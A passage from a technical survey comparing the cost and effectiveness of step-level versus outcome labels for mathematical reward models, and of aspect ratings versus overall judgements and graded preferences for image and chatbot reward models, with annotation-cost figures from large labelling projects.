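The step-trained model answered about 21 more questions correctly than the outcome-trained one. On the three AP exams, choosing solutions with the outcome-trained model gave worse results than a simple vote, possibly because a larger set of solutions is more likely to contain an incorrect one that the reward model scores highly. On the easiest fifth of the MATH problems, the outcome-trained model got slightly worse as the number of solutions grew, while the step-trained model did not.

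However, the two reward models had very different training sets. The outcome-trained model learned from 100 random solutions per problem, more than ten times as many solutions in total as PRM800K contains. PRM800K consists mostly of wrong solutions that the researchers picked for being convincing, and only 14% of its solutions reach the right answer. Each set was the researchers' best attempt at that kind of supervision, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

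To find out, they ran a smaller experiment in which the large step-trained model stood in for the annotators. They trained small reward models on identical sets of solutions, with between 1 and 200 solutions per problem, and varied only the labels:

- step labels from the large model, up to the first step it considered wrong
- one verdict per solution from the large model, which passed a solution only if it considered every step correct
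- one verdict per solution from checking the final answer

Step labels gave the best reward models at every training-set size. The large model's verdicts on whole solutions worked better as labels than final-answer checks did. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning, which final-answer checks mark as correct. They consider the large model's verdicts the fairer comparison for step labels, because the verdicts show what outcome labels could do in a field where such solutions are rare.

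This is the best evidence that step labels can produce higher final-answer accuracy than free verdicts on final answers. But the simulated annotator was more consistent than a real one, and it made a language model's mistakes, which may be easy for another language model to learn. It also could not have been built without the 800,000 steps that people had already labelled.

Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference between their result and the GSM8K result to the amount of data. PRM800K has 48 times as many labelled solutions as the GSM8K study. Their curves suggest that a few step labels perform about as well as many outcome labels, and that step labels outperform them as the number of step labels grows. The studies also used different tests. Lightman and colleagues never measured reasoning error, so their experiments can't show whether step labels improve the reasoning behind right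 answers.

### Does the first mistake come free?

The small experiment compared reward models on equal numbers of solutions, so converting its result into annotator hours requires knowing how much longer people take to label a solution's steps than to judge the same solution as a whole. Lightman and colleagues argue that the two take a similar amount of time if annotators stop at the first mistake, because without a final answer to check, "determining the correctness of a solution is equivalent to identifying its first mistake."

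Asking annotators to mark the first mistake adds almost no work when a solution is correct, because they must check every step before approving it and then have no mistake to locate. When a solution is wrong, this is true only if the annotator reads from the top and has no quicker way to see that something is wrong. Any mistake is enough to reject a solution, and the first may be much harder to find than a later one.

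One problem in the appendix to Lightman and colleagues' paper asks for the odd number t below 23 for which t × (t + 2) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 23. One solution gives t = 1. Annotators can reject that answer in a few seconds, because 1 × 3 is 3, not 1. To find the first mistake, they have to work through the algebra to the ninth step, where the model factors an expression incorrectly. They must also decide whether the eighth step, whose justification Lightman and colleagues call strange, already counts as wrong. In the timed studies too, marking faults took much longer than giving a verdict when the verdict didn't require finding every fault.

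PRM800K annotators also had to label every step, an average of about 11 labels per solution, whereas GSM8K annotators needed one click. At a second or two per label, this adds 11 to 22 seconds to each solution, or 9% to 18% if reading it takes two minutes. Deciding whether a correct step also makes progress takes further thought, but it made little difference to the results. Counting neutral steps as good gave 78.2% on MATH, and counting them as bad gave 77.4%.

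Neither research team timed its annotators, so the claim of similar cost is untested. A moderate overhead would not overturn the conclusion. If finding the first mistake took 30% longer than giving a verdict, total labelling time would be the same with 23% fewer solutions. That reduction seems easily achievable if a small amount of step labelling matches a large amount of outcome labelling. But the argument applies only where people have to give the verdicts, and for MATH problems a program gives them for free.

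### Choosing which solutions to label

The free final-answer check can also help decide which solutions annotators should label. For most of PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues showed annotators solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current reward model. The model must have misjudged at least one step in such a solution, so labeling the steps is sure to correct a mistake.

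In the small experiment, a first reward model, trained on one solution per problem, scored 1,000 solutions for each problem. Of the solutions then selected for labelling, 80% were the highest-scoring ones with wrong answers, and 20% were the highest-scoring of the rest. Judging by the slopes of the performance curves, this selection was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as picking solutions at random.

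Counting bits makes the gain plausible. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the program has already found its answer to be wrong. If the first mistake is equally likely to be in any step, locating it provides log₂(10), or 3.3 bits. For a solution with a right answer and a 10% chance of a hidden mistake, the earlier calculation gives 0.8 bits. An annotator therefore provides about four times as much information per solution by labeling solutions with wrong answers.

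The 2.6-fold gain is in label efficiency. Convincing mistakes probably take longer to find than obvious ones, and annotators have more steps to read when the mistake comes late. Selection saves annotator time as long as the chosen solutions take less than 2.6 times as long to label as random ones, which seems likely, though nobody has measured it. Lightman and colleagues retrained the selecting model between the ten rounds of the main phase of the large-scale collection, but in their small experiment repeated retraining was unstable and brought no improvement.

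Selecting solutions with wrong answers for labeling has two drawbacks. It works only where a program can check the answer, which excludes the fields where human step labels have no free alternative. It also means annotators see fewer solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. A developer who worries mainly about reasoning errors would need a different selection method, perhaps choosing solutions with right answers and low step scores.

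Later work also selected which solutions to label, but used a model instead of human annotators. In *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025), a reward model picked the solutions it was most uncertain about from more than a million, and a strong reasoning model labelled their steps. The resulting model set a new record on ProcessBench, a test of finding mistakes in solutions. The paper claims this took 6% of the usual annotation effort, measured in generated tokens because no people did the labelling.

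### Charging for every step

Yu, Gao and Wang (2023), in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, give a very different estimate of how much annotation step labels require. They calculated that process supervision on GSM8K needs 2,619,923 annotations and outcome supervision needs 7,473, a 350-fold difference. They had sampled 100 solutions for each of 7,473 questions, averaging 4.5 steps per solution, and counted one annotation for every step except the last, which contains the checkable answer. For outcome supervision, they counted one stored answer per question.

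The factor of 350 is 100 solutions times 3.5 steps. Most of it comes from labelling 100 solutions per question, which a project that pays annotators wouldn't do. The next table counts human judgements in three ways, leaving out discarded and duplicate work.

| What people judge | Judgements | Relative to 7,473 final answers |
|---|---|---|
| Every step of 100 solutions per question | 2,619,923 | 350 |
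| The first mistake in each of those solutions | 747,300 | 100 |
| The first mistake in the 1,560 solutions of the GSM8K study | 1,560 | 0.2 |

Each judgement in the last row takes longer than writing down a number, so the ratio of 0.2 doesn't mean that step labels are cheaper. But it shows that a ratio of annotation counts is a poor guide to cost unless it also states how many solutions the project needs to label. When Yu and colleagues counted a verdict on each solution in their second task, Game of 24, the gap shrank from 350-fold to fourfold.

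GPT-4 labelled the GSM8K steps and a program labelled the Game of 24 steps, so none of the 2.6 million labels came from people. On a sample of 116 solutions, GPT-4 agreed with three human annotators 86% to 87% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 88% to 91% of the time.

Yu and colleagues used their reward models to guide the policy as it wrote, keeping only the best partial solutions at each step. On GSM8K, outcome and step labels worked about equally well. With 100 candidates per step, 68.9% of the final candidates were correct with outcome labels and 69.1% with step labels. Step labels did much worse in Game of 24, where the player must combine four numbers to make 24. Keeping the best four of 20 candidates solved 78.7% of problems with outcome labels and 24.0% with step labels.

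A step can be correct and still useless. With the numbers 1, 1, 4 and 6, the step 4 + 6 = 10 is correct arithmetic, but no combination of 10, 1 and 1 makes 24. Labels for correctness and labels for usefulness agreed on only 56.9% of steps in Game of 24, compared with 98.6% on GSM8K. When a step was labelled good only if it could lead to a solution, the step-trained model solved 77.7% of the Game of 24 puzzles. Annotators may therefore need to judge whether each step can lead to a solution as well as whether it is correct, which is slower. In ordinary word problems, where a correct step is nearly always useful, that extra effort would be wasted, as the neutral labels in PRM800K seem to have been.

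### What developers train on now

Since 2023, developers have mostly chosen the free final-answer label over step labels for short-answer mathematics. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey by Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), describes how the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained two models, DeepSeekMath and DeepSeek-R1, with rule-based rewards. A program extracts the final answer and compares it with the known one, or runs generated code against tests. The survey credits this approach with substantial progress in both mathematics and programming. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, modern systems often combine exact matching with symbolic simplification and a separate reward for following the format, so that fewer correct answers are rejected because of their format.

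This kind of training still uses step labels, but machines now produce many of them, for example by sampling continuations of a partial solution. Yang and colleagues report that these machine-made labels can be worse than human ones, although filtering helps.

Stored answers take some effort too, since each new problem needs one, and in expert fields somebody has to work it out. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) therefore selects only some of the problems to acquire answers for during reinforcement learning. The time spent writing an answer is still spread over all the solutions the policy generates for that problem, whereas a step label applies to a single solution.

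The weakness that the GSM8K study measured also persists after the change of method. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) presents olympiad-style problems in which models reach the correct final answer through flawed reasoning, and describes this as frequent. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) makes the more general claim in its title. One of its tests gives a second model the question and the reasoning, and asks it to predict the answer. If the second model can't reach the same answer, the reasoning doesn't support that answer. Such tests measure the quality of reasoning without annotators, but they would miss a mistake that the second model also makes.

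### Where people still check steps

A proof has no final answer to compare, because the statement to be proved is already given. Someone has to read the argument to judge it, so c_h rises from zero to roughly the time needed to find the first mistake. c_h/c_f is then close to 1, and step labels need only a small advantage to justify their cost. Lightman and colleagues made their argument about the first mistake with this kind of field in mind.

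Recent human step labels for proofs seem to be used mainly to test automatic checkers. *Hard2Verify* (2025) is a benchmark of open-ended problems for which annotators labelled model solutions step by step while consulting official solutions. Most of the annotators had graduate-level training in mathematics. Each annotation went through three rounds of human review, and the whole process took more than 500 hours. The models usually began correctly and went wrong after a few steps, so an annotator who stopped at the first mistake would often finish early, whether labelling steps or giving only a verdict on the whole solution.

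*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) modifies the first-mistake rule. Its annotators record all relevant issues up to the first fatal error instead of stopping at a minor defect, because a small gap doesn't necessarily invalidate a proof. They also see a model's prediction of where the first error is, with instructions not to trust it. The predictions could shorten the search considerably, but annotators might also overlook mistakes that the model missed.

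Developers use models to check proofs during training. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a verifier that first lists the problems in a proof and then scores the whole proof as 1, 0.5 or 0, imitating how experts assess proofs. The score is a holistic label, and the list of problems serves as fine-grained feedback. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, to supervise the steps of proofs written in ordinary language. Its verifier's reward gives step labels a weight of 0.7 and the overall verdict a weight of 0.3. For a flawed proof, the step part is the share of correct steps the verifier recognises multiplied by the share of incorrect steps it recognises, so labelling every step as wrong earns nothing for this part. One model in the *LeanPRM* experiments is named after PRM800K, which suggests that other researchers are still reusing the human labels from 2023.

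People also calibrate these automatic readers, which takes far fewer labels than training one. In *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026), human annotators judged 600 items that a model had already judged, and the two agreed on 85.9%. The model voted eight times on each item. People found a substantive error in 7.5% of cases where the model found none in all eight votes, and in 30.2% of cases where it found none in seven of the eight. These judgements showed that even a single dissenting vote is a good reason to reject a proof.

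Research-level mathematics may need human readers for longer. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested an automatic agent that checked every step of 21 difficult proofs. The agent failed to verify three valid proofs because its underlying model lacked knowledge of the field's conventions. It also had difficulty with flawed proofs that presented false but unfamiliar claims in a rigorous style. Finding such errors takes a specialist, who is paid more per hour than an ordinary annotator, so wages would matter as much as time in the break-even rule.

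The case for human step labels is similar in scientific reasoning and long agent tasks, such as operating a computer through many screens, but there is little published evidence. Yang and colleagues note that agent tasks may have several valid outcomes and that human evaluation gets more expensive as interactions get longer. The systems they describe mostly automate evaluation. One trains a model to describe what has changed on the screen and rewards each action accordingly. Another shows screenshots to a vision-language model and counts a task as completed only if repeated judgements are unanimous.

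Stopping at the first mistake would also work less well for agents. A fatal error in a proof invalidates whatever depends on it, but an agent that opens the wrong menu can close it and finish the job, and a reasoning model can correct its own mistake. An annotator who stopped at the first wrong action would miss the recovery, so these tasks probably need labels on later steps too. Judging the outcome might take only a look at the final screen, in which case labeling the steps would take many times longer.

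## Ratings on several aspects against one overall judgement

A picture has no reasoning steps or final answer to check, so annotators who want to record more than "good" or "bad" have to describe its qualities, such as whether it looks distorted or leaves out something in the prompt. They can do the same for a chatbot's answer. Annotators don't have to locate each fault to give these aspect labels, but they do have to answer another question for every aspect added.

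### Twelve aspects of a picture

Collins and colleagues used about 5,000 pictures that the image generators DALL-E and Stable Diffusion had made from more than 1,300 prompts. They trained reward models on the pictures from half of the prompts, about 2,500 in all. Nine people had rated each picture from 1 to 4 for how well it would suit a purpose, such as a phone background, a T-shirt or a presentation slide, and the average rating served as the holistic label.

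The aspect labels came from software. The researchers asked PaLI, a model that answers questions about pictures, whether each picture was distorted, photorealistic, bright, captivating, chaotic, visually compelling, disturbing or funny. For four more aspects, they used a program that checks whether a picture matches the nouns, adjectives, verbs and relations in its prompt. If the prompt mentions a green backpack, the program might check the backpack's colour.

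The holistic reward model predicted an overall score directly from the picture. In the fine-grained model, a small neural network first predicted the aspects, and a weighted sum of its predictions then gave the overall score. This is similar to how Wu and colleagues combined separate reward models for long answers. The researchers fitted the weights to the same human ratings used to train the holistic model.

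The holistic model predicted people's ratings of new pictures better than the fine-grained model when both were trained on the same number of pictures. It also did better for the same annotation budget, with each aspect counted as one label. The researchers had instead expected aspects to help most when labelled pictures were scarce. Adding the four prompt-matching aspects to the eight quality aspects improved the fine-grained model, but the holistic model still did better.

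Predicting overall ratings favours the holistic model, so the researchers also asked people to compare newly generated pictures that the two models scored highly. Three people judged each of 194 pairs on which the models disagreed strongly. The picture that the holistic model scored higher won 149 votes (25.6%) and the one that the fine-grained model scored higher won 145 (24.9%), while 49.5% of votes were "unsure". The holistic model's lead in predicting ratings therefore did not carry over to choosing new pictures.

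### What the aspects cost in time

The raters also compared the same pairs on each of the eight quality aspects, in separate tasks. The last column of the table divides the average time by the share of answers that weren't "unsure".

| Question | Seconds per answer | Unsure | Seconds per decided answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which picture is better overall? | 52.7 | 49.5% | 104 |
| More distorted? | 56.1 | 31.3% | 82 |
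| More chaotic? | 24.1 | 73.9% | 92 |
| More captivating? | 20.2 | 62.5% | 54 |
| More photorealistic? | 19.4 | 37.5% | 31 |
| More disturbing? | 19.2 | 83.2% | 114 |
| Brighter? | 18.4 | 43.6% | 33 |
| More visually compelling? | 16.2 | 63.6% | 45 |
| Funnier? | 12.8 | 98.6% | 914 |

Most single aspects took less than half as long to judge as overall quality. Distortion took longer, probably because raters had to inspect hands, faces and backgrounds for faults. Raters reached clear preferences fastest on brightness and photorealism, but that speed is useful only if people care about those qualities. They answered "Funnier" fastest of all, but the answers were almost useless because the pictures didn't differ in how funny they were.

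Rating all eight aspects took 186 seconds per picture, 3.5 times as long as the overall judgement. To break even, the aspect ratings would have to cut the number of pictures needed by about 72%, but in this experiment they didn't cut it at all. The two-stage model also needs some overall ratings to set its weights. If annotators gave an overall rating for every picture too, the total would be 239 seconds per picture and the required cut would be 78%.

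These figures probably overstate the cost, because raters had to look at each pair again for every question. Asking everything in one sitting would save only a limited amount of time, though. The quickest question took 12.8 seconds, so looking at the pair presumably took no longer than that. Subtracting 12.8 seconds from each of seven of the eight questions leaves a total of 97 seconds, which is 1.8 times as long as the overall judgement, so matching it would require a cut of 46%. The times are also only a stand-in for the cost of the training labels, because the raters compared pairs while the reward models learned from scores for single pictures.

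### When the right aspects are known

The holistic model may have won because the researchers had picked the wrong aspects. They tested this with a second experiment in which they knew exactly what made a picture good. They replaced the human ratings with a decision tree that checked whether PaLI had called the picture photorealistic, then visually compelling, then chaotic, and labelled the picture good or bad.

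A model trained on those three aspects beat a model trained only on the verdicts. A plausible reason is that the aspect labels show which check a picture failed, while the verdict "bad" does not. Training on all eight quality aspects brought little further improvement. Training on the five aspects that the rule ignored gave much worse results than training on the verdicts alone, even though the model used related qualities, such as "captivating" in place of "visually compelling".

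The choice of aspects also affects labelling time. At the measured speeds, rating the three relevant aspects takes 60 seconds, only 13% longer than an overall judgement, so the total time would be the same if the number of pictures fell by 12%. Rating the other five would add 127 seconds and improve accuracy by almost nothing.

The experiment's setup favoured aspects, because PaLI supplied both the training labels and the answers that the rule relied on. In the first experiment, PaLI described the aspects while people gave the overall ratings. If PaLI and the raters had different ideas of "captivating", the first stage learned the wrong thing. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) gives some reason to doubt machine-made aspect scores. In its experiments, reward models trained on aspect scores for chatbot answers did better with 20,000 samples scored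 by people than with 240,000 scored by GPT models. The two sets also contained different prompts and answers, so the source of the scores may not explain the whole gap.

The two-stage design is another possible cause. Its second stage receives only the predicted aspects, so it loses anything else that people liked about a picture, while the holistic model could use any information in its input. A model that predicted the aspects alongside the overall score, rather than computing the score only from them, would not have this weakness, but Collins and colleagues didn't test one. They also used fixed numerical descriptions of the pictures as input to both models. Even with the right three aspects, the fine-grained model fell short of a perfect score on a rule that it should have been able to learn, and they suspect the fixed descriptions were the reason.

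The holistic labels were also unusually good, since each averaged nine people's ratings. With only one rating per picture, the overall scores would be noisier, and aspects might add more. The first experiment therefore shows that machine-made aspects, used in this way, did not improve on careful overall ratings. It can't show whether human aspect labels would have.

### Five aspects of a chatbot's answer

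Nvidia's *HelpSteer* (2023) had about 200 annotators in the United States rate chatbot answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Helpfulness is listed as an aspect, but it works as an overall rating.

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) kept the five ratings but had an average of 3.4 people rate each answer, where the original dataset had used one. The project engaged about 1,000 annotators through the contractor Scale AI. Annotators rated two answers to the same prompt in sequence, so that they could calibrate one score against the other. The project discarded about half of all annotations, which left 21,362 rated answers to 10,681 prompts.

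Wang and colleagues trained reward models on several datasets, all starting from the language model Llama 3 70B. They tested the models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. The model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8%, compared with 73.9% for the one trained on HH-RLHF, a collection of more than 160,000 preference pairs. The researchers credit the difference partly to the aspect ratings, which give the model more information than a plain preference does.

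The paper's own comparison of four datasets makes that explanation doubtful. The model trained on the original HelpSteer, which has the same five aspects, scored lowest, at 66.1%. Careful annotation and stronger answers probably explain more of HelpSteer2's success than the number of aspects does.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) compared aspect ratings with overall judgements more closely, using the same answers. After rating both answers in a pair on the five aspects, annotators said which was better and by how much (slightly better, better or much better), and justified their choice in writing. The team kept the three most similar judgements per pair, then removed pairs on which annotators still disagreed widely or had no clear favourite, leaving 7,118.

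They then trained reward models on different parts of these labels, always starting from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct.

| Labels used for training | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Preferences, without the degree | 91.5% |
| Ratings on all five aspects | 92.4% |
| Preferences, weighted by degree | 92.7% |
| Helpfulness ratings only | 93.0% |
| Helpfulness ratings, then preferences weighted by degree | 93.7% |

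The model that scored five aspects did 0.6 points worse on RewardBench than the model that scored only helpfulness, even though the aspect weights were tuned on RewardBench itself. To combine the five scores into one, the researchers tried every weight from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1, about four million combinations, and kept the best. The helpfulness model needed no such tuning. The gap amounts to about 18 test items, which is too few to show that aspects do harm, and the aspect model was ahead on the hardest chat questions, 85.5% to 84.2%. But there is no sign of an overall gain that would justify four extra ratings per answer.

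The study doesn't report annotation times, so we can't compare how long the two kinds of label take. This matters little here, because a label that doesn't improve the reward model isn't worth any extra time. Rating the aspects may still have helped indirectly. Everyone rated them before giving a preference, and rating correctness may have made annotators check facts they would otherwise have missed. If so, the aspect questions improved the holistic labels. A reward model trained on those labels alone would then benefit too, which would hide the gain. A group that gave only preferences would have shown whether this happened.

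### Why four extra ratings added so little

The next table combines three measurements from the two HelpSteer2 studies. Agreement is a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The last column shows how often annotators' written justifications for their preferences mentioned the aspect, as detected by a language model.

| Aspect | Agreement between annotators | Correlation with helpfulness | Mentioned in justifications |
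|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.79 | 1 | 78% |
| Correctness | 0.79 | 0.94 | 61% |
| Coherence | 0.43 | 0.50 | 30% |
| Verbosity | 0.55 | 0.06 | 24% |
| Complexity | 0.43 | 0.18 | 8% |

Correctness clearly matters to people, but its ratings have a 0.94 correlation with helpfulness ratings, so they give the reward model almost no additional information. The correlation may be this high because annotators value correctness above all else, or because their impression of one quality carried over to the next rating. Verbosity and complexity are different from helpfulness, but they hardly affect it, and annotators agreed less about them.

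Coherence correlates moderately with helpfulness, so rating it might have been useful, but most answers were already coherent, with an average score of 3.6 out of 4. Annotators therefore saw few incoherent answers, which lowers the agreement figure and leaves a reward model little to learn from. As models improve, some aspects will no longer be worth rating.

HelpSteer2 combined its five ratings into one reward for training policies. It weighted helpfulness by 0.65, correctness by 0.8 and coherence by 0.45, and gave complexity and verbosity no weight.

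### Effects on the trained model

None of the HelpSteer papers compares two policies that differ only in whether their rewards came from aspect ratings or overall judgements. The closest evidence is a set of tests in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, all scored by GPT-4 models. MT Bench scores are out of 10, while AlpacaEval and Arena Hard scores are the percentage of wins against a fixed opponent.

| Training of the policy | MT Bench | AlpacaEval | Arena Hard |
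|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama 3.1 70B Instruct) | 8.22 | 38.1 | 55.7 |
| DPO on preferences | 8.66 | 40.4 | 52.8 |
| DPO on pairs made from helpfulness ratings | 8.61 | 32.6 | 47.7 |
| PPO, reward model trained on ratings and preferences | 8.74 | 43.8 | 58.6 |
| PPO, reward model trained on five aspects | 8.71 | 38.2 | 49.3 |

The two DPO rows compare two kinds of overall judgement. Annotators' direct preferences did better than pairs that the researchers made by picking the answer with the higher helpfulness score. One reason is that ratings on a five-point scale often tie. Annotators still consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores, and deriving pairs from ratings loses that information.

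In the PPO rows, the model trained on five aspects scored lower on all three tests, but its reward model also started from an older version of Llama, which could explain the gap as much as the labels could.

Aspect scores were useful for controlling the policy. HelpSteer2 used them to train a policy with SteerLM, which lets developers request an answer with chosen scores, such as high correctness and medium verbosity. This policy scored 8.28 on MT Bench, against 8.13 for PPO and 8.04 for DPO with the same starting model, but it scored below both on AlpacaEval.

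Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) returned to overall judgements in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. Instead of five ratings, annotators gave one graded preference and justified it in one or two sentences. More than 6,400 people took part, and three to five of them judged each of the 40,476 pairs. The project sought specialists for science, programming and languages other than English.

Using the same starting model, Wang and colleagues compared the new labels with the older preferences on two newer tests. On RM-Bench, which includes wrong answers that differ from the right one by as little as a word, the best model trained on the new labels scored 82.4%, compared with 77.3% for the older preferences. On JudgeBench, which covers reasoning, mathematics, coding and knowledge, the scores were 73.7% and 68.6%. Training a policy with a reward model based on the new English-language labels raised its Arena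 Hard score from 62.4 to 87.0, compared with 80.7 using the earlier reward model. These gains don't isolate the effect of dropping aspect ratings, because the new data are also larger and more varied, but the team achieved them without asking for such ratings.

### Degrees of preference

Annotators can also give more detail without splitting the judgement into aspects, by recording how much better one output is. Someone who has read both answers can often tell, and choosing "slightly better" takes no extra click. Whether this information helped depended on how the training loss used it. Wang and colleagues multiplied each pair's loss by 1, 2 or 3 according to the strength of the preference, which raised the RewardBench score from 91.5% to 92.7%. Requiring the reward model to separate stronger preferences by a wider margin brought no gain.

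Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, work out what such grades mean. They treat a label Z as an estimate of the share of people who would prefer the first output. A clear win is 1, a tie 0.5 and a clear loss 0, while "slightly better" is 0.75. The loss is

−Z log σ( R(first) − R(second) ) − (1 − Z) log σ( R(second) − R(first) )

With Z = 1, this is the usual loss for preference pairs, and it keeps pushing the two scores apart. With Z = 0.75, the loss is lowest when the first output scores about 1.1 points higher than the second, because σ(1.1) is about 0.75. The reward model therefore learns to give the two outputs similar scores.

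Suppose that 80% of people would prefer the first answer. Yes/no labels have a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 around that share. If annotators can also call a tie, counted as half a win, they could give the same average with 40% ties and 60% wins, which lowers the variance to 0.06. With five grades, the variance could be as low as 0.01. In the best case, one five-grade label is as precise as 16 yes/no labels about that pair.

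Real gains will be much smaller, because the calculation assumes that annotators can estimate what other people would prefer and that their errors cancel out. Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would agree. In their experiments, reward models trained on finer grades were more accurate, both on data like the training set and on different data. Including some ties also helped. One of the four conditions used the exact share of people who would agree, which no single annotator could supply.

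Developers don't always use the grades they pay for. According to Liu and colleagues, Meta's Llama 3 team collected four degrees of preference, then merged the two strongest and discarded the rest.

Ratings and preferences between two answers also seem to capture slightly different things. Models trained on either one alone scored about the same on RewardBench (93.0% for ratings and 92.7% for preferences), while training on helpfulness ratings first and preferences afterwards gave 93.7%. The second round of training brought no improvement when it used pairs made from the ratings instead of the annotators' preferences.

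### Choosing which aspects to ask about

The results for pictures and text are easiest to reconcile if aspect ratings help only when developers know which aspects matter, those aspects strongly affect the overall judgement, and annotators can tell them apart. The decision tree met all three conditions by design. In HelpSteer2, correctness strongly affected the overall judgement but was hard to separate from it. Verbosity was easier to separate, but it had little effect on the overall judgement.

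Developers can check this before paying for a full set of labels. Collins and colleagues mention selecting the aspects that correlate best with the overall score, which requires overall labels for some of the data. Selecting by correlation alone would favour correctness in HelpSteer2, so a pilot should also test whether an aspect improves predictions of the overall score beyond what the other labels provide. At the speeds measured for pictures, a pilot with 200 items, eight aspects and an overall judgement would take about 13 hours. If it showed three aspects were enough, a project with 2,500 items would save 88 hours by leaving out the other five.

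The aspects that matter may also differ between people and purposes. Collins and colleagues note that a user may want a picture of an owl to be photorealistic for a presentation but not for a T-shirt. Their overall ratings averaged across such purposes, so no reward model trained on them could learn the difference. Separate aspect scores could be reweighted as in Wu and colleagues' study, provided they cover the aspects that vary.

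Human datasets that could test this more directly are starting to appear. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses MultiPref, a collection of preference pairs in which annotators gave an overall preference and separate preferences for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. MultiPref also records whether each preference was clear or slight and how long the annotator took. Training one reward model on the overall preferences and another on the separate ones would avoid the simulated labels of the picture study. However, MultiPref records a single time for the whole task, so it would not show how much of that time annotators spent on the separate aspects.

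Even a single overall judgement depends on a choice of aspects, because the guidelines tell annotators what to value. Annotators for the programming part of HelpSteer3-Preference had to consider comments and coding style as well as whether the code was right. A reward model trained only on those labels scored 54.8% on JudgeBench's coding questions, barely better than guessing. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because the test rewards only correct code. The training labels mixed correctness with style, and a developer can't separate the two afterwards from an overall preference. Separate scores for correctness and style might have been worth the extra time, since programmers can usually tell whether code is wrong or merely untidy.

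## Costs recorded in large labelling projects

Large labelling projects usually collect only one kind of label. Their records show what a project paid per item, how many items its annotators labelled in a week and how much work it discarded, all of which small experiments measure badly. The records don't show what the same annotators would have achieved with the other format. They are therefore good evidence for the cost per item in the break-even rule, c_f or c_h, but poor evidence for n_f/n_h.

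### Nine months of preference pairs

*Skywork-Reward-V2* records the cost of holistic labels in unusual detail. Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 preference pairs a week for about nine months. Each pair took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes and cost between $0.10 and $0.70. Over the whole period, that comes to 78,000 to 117,000 pairs at a total cost of $8,000 to $82,000. Some annotators were authors who worked without pay, so the total leaves out part of the labour.

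The slowest pairs took 30 times as long to label as the quickest, but the most expensive cost only 7 times as much as the cheapest. If the quickest pairs were also the cheapest and the slowest the most expensive, annotators earned $36 an hour on the quickest and $8.40 on the slowest. When a project pays per item, a fine-grained format that doubles the labelling time may not double the cost, because annotators earn less per hour.

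These figures also come from the easier part of the work. Annotators gave priority to pairs with an objectively better answer, and language models had already checked many of those answers for correctness. Annotators skipped any pair they couldn't decide on. A project would pay more if it had to label every pair, or if it discarded half of its annotations, as HelpSteer2 did.

The researchers used the human labels mainly to guide models, which filtered and relabelled a much larger pool of existing pairs. In an early version of the dataset, 290,000 curated pairs were enough for a reward model with 8 billion parameters to beat the previous best open one, which had 70 billion. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the starting set brought almost no improvement. Those pairs had no original human labels, because the project had moved all pairs with such labels into an earlier stage, so the result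 doesn't show that more human preferences would have been useless.

The project also tested ways to help annotators use their time on each preference better. The same people labelled three similar sets of pairs with different kinds of help, and the researchers trained a reward model on each set.

| What annotators worked with | Average score of the reward model |
|---|---|
| No new labels (starting model) | 71.0 |
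| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
| The same, plus model-written notes on what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
| The same, plus search engines, language models and rules for using them | 74.2 |

Before the test, reward models trained on the three sets had scored up to 0.6 points apart, so the first gain of 0.4 could be chance. The gain of 3.2 with the full set of tools is too large to be chance. Looking up facts and running code probably took longer than reading two answers, but *Skywork-Reward-V2* gives only one range of times for all its annotation, so the gain per hour is unknown. The annotators still recorded only which answer was better, so extra time can improve a holistic label without making it finer. A comparison with span labels should therefore give both groups of annotators the same tools.

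For planning, the researchers suggest adding up three kinds of cost:

total cost = (human pairs × human price) + (model-labelled pairs × model price) + (filtered pairs × filtering price)

In one example, a developer has $50,000 and pays $0.50 for a human-labelled pair, $0.05 for a model-labelled pair and $0.01 for a filtered pair. The whole budget would buy 100,000 human-labelled pairs. The example's alternative is 50,000 human-labelled pairs, 500,000 model-labelled pairs and several million filtered pairs, but the first two alone cost $50,000. A mix that fits the budget is 50,000 human-labelled, 250,000 model-labelled and 1.25 million filtered pairs. Fine-grained labels would raise the price of each human-labelled pair. To make up for it, they would have to reduce the number of such pairs needed.

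### Corrections to image descriptions

In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) collected a more laborious kind of label. Annotators rewrote every segment of a vision-language model's answer that the picture didn't support, such as a wrong object or a wrong time on a clock. They labelled about 1,400 answers, which averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments. About 41% of the corrections concerned objects, 20% positions and 17% numbers.

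The original and the corrected answer form a preference pair that differs only where the model was wrong. The researchers trained on these pairs with a version of DPO that gives the corrected tokens extra weight when it scores an answer:

score = [ sum of log p over unchanged tokens + γ × (sum of log p over corrected tokens) ] / N

Here p is the probability the model gives to a token, γ is a number above 1, and N is the number of unchanged tokens plus γ times the number of corrected ones. If 8 of 64 tokens are corrected and γ is 5, the corrected tokens carry 42% of the weight instead of 12.5%.

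Yu and colleagues report that training on 1,400 labelled answers cut hallucinations (statements that the picture doesn't support) by 34.8%, and that their model outperformed LLaVA-RLHF, which was trained on 10,000 labelled items. The table shows results from their human evaluation on 146 test items and an automatic score for complex reasoning.

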